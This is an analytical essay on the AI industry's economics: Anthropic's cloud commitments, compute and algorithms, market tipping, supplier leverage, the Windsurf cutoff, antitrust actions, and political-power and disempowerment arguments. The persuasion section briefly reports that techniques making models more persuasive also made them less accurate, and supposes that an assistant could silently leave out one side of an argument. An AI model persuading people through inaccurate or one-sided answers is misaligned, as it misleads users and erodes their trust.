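Anthropic owes three cloud companies a minimum amount even if it doesn't use their capacity. Its amended IPO filing puts these minimums at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The agreements end between 2033 and 2036, and the minimums come to roughly $35 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at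 an annual rate, so these minimums would take about half its current revenue. But Anthropic also has other suppliers. Tully puts seven large contracts at $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel.

Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. They can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand falls, Anthropic still owes the cloud companies, so it bears much of the risk of a data center it doesn't own.

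### How far compute decides

Having the most chips does not guarantee a company the best models, because a model's quality also depends on algorithms, the methods used to build and train it. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have dominated recent progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that this count includes the later stages of training, though a reply suggests that the largest models may have used more.

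A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million if a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, or 40 times as much. The final training run is therefore a small part of a leading developer's spending on compute. The rest goes on experiments, failed training runs and serving customers.

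Other estimates attribute more of AI's progress to compute. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows more than fourfold a year and the efficiency of algorithms grows 2.5-fold, for a combined tenfold yearly increase. Kaplan says outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models used, which would mean algorithms contributed more. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

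Better algorithms help followers as well as leaders. If algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, a $140 million training run would cost $56 million to repeat a year later and about $22 million the year after that. A follower gets this saving only by learning or rediscovering the leader's methods, which the leader tries to keep secret. Finding new methods takes many experiments, which is why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

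Anthropic rents most of its compute, some of it from competitors, so it may have an interest in playing down the importance of owning chips. Its contracts are better evidence of how much it values compute than its statements are, because a company that thought compute unimportant would not promise to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Compute seems to determine which companies can search for better methods, but it doesn't determine which of them will have the best model in a given month.

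### Why the lead could grow

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, warn that the fierce competition among leading developers may not last. Large fixed costs favor developers with many users, and one general model can serve many industries. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning that one developer gets so far ahead that its size keeps rivals from catching up. They also worry that if a leading developer owns other stages of the supply chain, it could use its position in one stage to win in another.

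Usage data could have the same effect. A developer whose agents handle millions of insurance claims can find and fix their failures in a way that a rival with few customers can't. This is the same feedback from data that Hadfield and Koh expect to favor large firms, but its strength is still an assumption. Contracts that forbid training on business customers' data also limit this feedback.

Hadfield and Koh also point out that an agent's value may depend on which agents other people use. If one company's agents cooperate especially well with each other, a supplier whose customers all use them has a reason to use them too. A dominant developer could sell competing shops agents that tend to keep prices high. The shops would pay for this without having made any agreement with each other.

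AI that does AI research could widen a lead faster than either of these. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", so that its models help build better models, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails. Suppose two developers would each normally make 12 months of progress in a year. If the leader's better models speed up its research by half and the follower's by a quarter, the leader makes 18 months of progress and the follower 15, so a three-month lead grows to six months. The effect would be weaker if followers could copy the results or if all developers ran into the same shortage of compute.

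Concentration is risky even when prices stay low, because many companies may make the same mistake at once. If ten banks all use the same model, a flaw in it affects all ten, rather than just one as it would if each bank used a different model. Hadfield and Koh compare this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share values within 15 minutes.

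### Rivals, falling prices and open models

The AI market has not yet tipped to a single company. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45% from the second to the third, based on figures in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to customers' dislike of some Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Demand may also dip in summer. But if Anthropic's customers had no alternative, it would have had less to fear from a rival's good release.

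The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens, or pieces of words, in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A business with a simple task, such as sorting emails, gets nearly all of this saving, but one that always wants the newest model may pay as much as before, because developers charge more for their best models.

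Open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. The best of them, mostly from Chinese companies, are some months behind the leading commercial models. Suppose a commercial model saves an insurer $10 on each claim, while an open-weight model saves $8 and costs $1 to run. The open-weight model leaves the insurer $7 better off, so the commercial developer can charge at most $3 per claim. If the open-weight model improves until it saves $9.50, the developer can charge at most $1.50.

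This check works best for tasks that last year's models already do well. It is weaker where a small difference in ability is worth a lot, such as finding a flaw in a bank's security before a thief does. It also doesn't check cloud companies and chip designers, who still get paid if companies switch from commercial models to open-weight ones, because those models need computers to run too.

Open-weight developers may also stop publishing new models, though they can't recall those that people have already downloaded. Governments might restrict publication too. Goldfarb favors wide access but warns that it also spreads dangerous tools, such as those for cyberattacks and misinformation. An open-weight model's developer can't cut off customers who have downloaded it, which protects honest customers but also those who misuse the model.

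### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Google rents compute to Anthropic, owns shares in it, uses its Claude models and competes with them through Gemini. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more. Google can delay some of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for the compute capacity covered by their agreements.

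These investments don't give the cloud companies control of Anthropic. Amazon agreed to limit its stake to 12% and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's business partners mainly hold shares without votes. The founders' company will have 50.1% of votes on general matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the board. In property-rights terms, the founders and the trust decide what Anthropic does with its models, while Google and Amazon decide what happens to their data centers in situations the contracts don't cover.

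Anthropic also rents compute from SpaceXAI, which develops the competing model Grok. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there by 2029, and expected to be paying about $3.1 billion a month by December 2026. After early 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. If SpaceXAI decided it needed the chips for Grok, Anthropic would have three months to find a replacement. If Anthropic canceled, SpaceXAI would lose $3.1 billion a month unless it found another use for the chips. Each company therefore has some leverage over the other, and which has more depends on whether chips or customers are harder to find at the time.

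Vertical integration is one way to reduce this dependence. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers. Tully describes a halfway step in which Anthropic buys the chips and other equipment, about 80% of a data center's cost, and another company operates the building. This protects Anthropic from a landlord who wants the chips back, but leaves it with the chips if demand falls or a better chip comes out.

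The money for AI chips may come from a supplier. Broadcom, which helps design AI chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and lends it money to pay the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. At 9% a year, $1 billion borrowed this way grows to about $1.54 billion after five years. Anthropic gets chips now, and Broadcom makes a sale but bears part of the risk that Anthropic can't pay later.

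Other companies are moving into neighboring stages. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would design chips with Broadcom. Model developers have also moved toward customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, with Codex and Claude Code, now compete with coding tools from companies that buy their models.

These relationships are hard to follow from outside. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's filing with its partners' filings and counted 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships, of which only four were named in both Anthropic's filing and the partner's. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but doesn't name Akamai in its filing.

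### How Windsurf lost access to Claude

Windsurf made an AI coding tool that let customers choose among several developers' models, and many chose Claude. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf.

Windsurf bought as much Claude capacity as it could from other companies, stopped offering Claude to free users, and cut the price of using Google's Gemini instead. Customers could still connect their own Claude accounts, but this was less convenient. Kaplan explained Anthropic's decision in an interview, saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic was also short of compute and wanted to save what it had for customers who would stay.

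All the conditions for hold-up were present. Windsurf had built its product and subscriber base partly on Claude, an investment that was worth less without the model, and it had no contract guaranteeing supply. Suppose a coding tool earns $100 million a year with its most popular model and $40 million without it. Once the tool exists, the model's developer could demand up to $60 million a year more before the tool's owner would do better to drop the model.

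Anthropic, however, refused to supply a company that a rival was about to own, rather than asking for more money. Competition lawyers call this kind of refusal foreclosure. It exposed the same weakness, but paying more might not have solved the problem.

Later events are better evidence that ownership was the reason. OpenAI's deal collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers in a $2.4 billion agreement, and another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then regained access to Claude. The product and most of its customers were the same as in June, but OpenAI was no longer the buyer. Anthropic's supply of compute may also have improved, which could help explain the restored access.

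Companies in Windsurf's position can protect themselves by supporting several models, as Windsurf did, or by making their own. Windsurf released a coding model in May 2025, and its competitor Cursor released one in October. Making a model may become easier for small firms as training gets cheaper, especially if they start from an open-weight model. But they then have to pay to develop a model as well as a product, a cost they avoided by buying from Anthropic.

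### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue, some rights to be consulted and access to sensitive information. The AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other startups to get compute, but they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

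Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether the same partnerships counted as mergers. In 2024 it decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's relationship with Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation. In March 2025 it reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because it found that Microsoft had influence but had not gained control. Merger law fits these deals badly because it is based on a change of control, and a cloud company can gain a good deal of power from a supply contract without controlling the developer.

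American courts have dealt with AI mainly through older cases. The Justice Department won a case against Google over its search monopoly in 2024 and at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped that demand in March 2025. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from distributing its Gemini app through exclusive deals, as it had done with its search engine. The ruling was an unusual attempt to act before a company had extended its control of one market to the next.

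European authorities have acted on distribution too. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating Meta's plan to keep other companies' general AI assistants off WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own. That month, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule while the authority investigated. Regulators have so far opened more inquiries into chips and cloud contracts than they have issued orders, although these earlier stages of the chain are at least as concentrated as the later ones.

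### Who has gained so far

Ordinary AI ability has become cheap, but leading chips, data centers with enough electricity and the newest models are still scarce. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers own much of what the chips require, the cloud companies own most of the large data centers, and a few developers own the newest models. Each developer's lead is valuable but may last only months.

The number of application companies has grown quickly, while the number of firms at the earlier stages has stayed small. Nvidia's profit shows that the owner of a scarce input has done best so far, though customers have also gained a lot from falling prices. Cloud companies can deny compute to developers, and developers can deny models to application companies, as happened to Windsurf. Application companies usually have more alternative suppliers than large developers do.

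### From economic to political power

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways economic concentration could lead to concentrated political power. Large companies can spend more on influencing politicians. Companies whose AI answers people's questions can influence what they learn about politics. And if AI makes education less rewarding, people may acquire fewer of the skills that help them take part in a democracy. They stress that the outcome depends on whether anyone holds the powerful to account.

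The evidence for the first of these is disputed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2014 study by Gilens and Page, which found that American policy followed the preferences of wealthy people and organized interests much more closely than those of average citizens. Later researchers reexamined the same 1,779 policy questions and found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, which is a smaller advantage than the original study suggests.

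AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others promised more than $100 million to a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Competition between the companies may limit what each can achieve politically where their interests differ. It is a weaker check on questions where they agree, such as how heavily to tax AI companies.

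For the second route, there is evidence that AI can persuade people, but little that its owners have used it to gain power. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking with the models changed participants' views on political issues, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, and no rival source argued against the model, so the effect on an election could be much smaller. A subtler risk is that a popular assistant could leave out one side of an argument, which users may not notice.

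The third route is the most speculative. People with more education tend to take part more in democratic politics, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call it an open question whether AI will make people study less, and whether those who do would also take part less.

### If nobody needs workers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a more radical argument about why powerful people pay attention to everyone else. They compare AI to oil. A government that relies on oil revenue needs few of its citizens to be educated, healthy or productive, so it has less reason to invest in them. They fear that AI could put every government and large firm in a similar position.

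Taxes show how this might work. More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of it on wages. Suppose a government collects $80 of every $100 in taxes from workers and $20 from companies. A general strike would quickly cut off most of its revenue. If AI reversed the proportions, a strike would cost the government much less, but a few AI companies could threaten to move abroad and take much of its revenue with them.

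*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and to the state's use of force. Companies, governments and cultural institutions have stayed roughly in line with what people want because they have needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An unpopular ruler, for example, has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence even if nobody intends it and no AI system tries to seize power. Each change can also speed up the next, as when companies that use few workers lobby for laws that suit them.

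Oil states are the closest thing to a test, but the evidence is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed each country over time and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. If AI works the same way, countries with strong institutions have less to fear than countries without them.

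Retired people are another difficult case for the argument. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, largely because so many of them vote. But they live among working relatives who expect to retire themselves. A society in which hardly anybody worked would not have this group of workers to support everyone else.

These arguments are conjectures about a future in which AI replaces most human labor. Payroll data from across American industries don't yet show a clear effect of AI even on hiring. A government that needs its workers less may also not ignore them, because voters can still remove it from office. The main disagreement is over whether voting rights would survive for long if voters had no other way to put pressure on the state.

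### What could keep power accountable

Voting is the most direct protection, since it doesn't depend on having a job. It works only if officials obey election results and voters can find out what the government is doing. Laws that require human officials to make certain decisions, such as arrests, would keep people in a position to refuse an unlawful order. They would also make government slower and more expensive than it might otherwise be.

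Taxation could spread the gains. Korinek, who is affiliated with both the University of Virginia and Anthropic's research institute, warns that income could become more concentrated than ever before if labor loses its value and most of the benefit goes to the owners of capital. He discusses universal basic income, which would pay everyone, and universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the capital that produces income. A share may be harder to take away than a payment that parliament votes on every year.

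If a public fund owned 5% of American AI companies and they made $1 trillion a year in profit, the fund would receive $50 billion, or about $150 for each person in the country. Paying everyone $10,000 a year would cost more than $3 trillion, which is possible only if AI makes the economy much larger or the public owns a much bigger share of it. Countries without large AI companies would have little to tax, and Korinek considers the global distribution of income the hardest part of the problem.

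Competition law can keep several developers in business, so no single company controls the systems a government or its voters rely on. But it is a poor answer to the argument about unneeded workers, because ten competing companies could replace as many people as one. Wide access has a similar limit. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, as Goldfarb notes, but using a model doesn't give anyone a share of the profit or a say in how its owner runs it.

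Governments can also use their power against AI companies. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. People who fear powerful companies may welcome a state strong enough to overrule them, but those who fear a state that no longer needs its citizens have reason to want some companies that can refuse its demands.

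If Drago and Laine are right, workers would find it easier to win public ownership or stronger voting rights now than after employers and governments stop needing them. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that governments can help the lowest earners by steering technology toward uses that raise their pay, but that this becomes less effective as labor's role in the economy shrinks. Strikes and any other pressure that depends on work would probably become less effective too.
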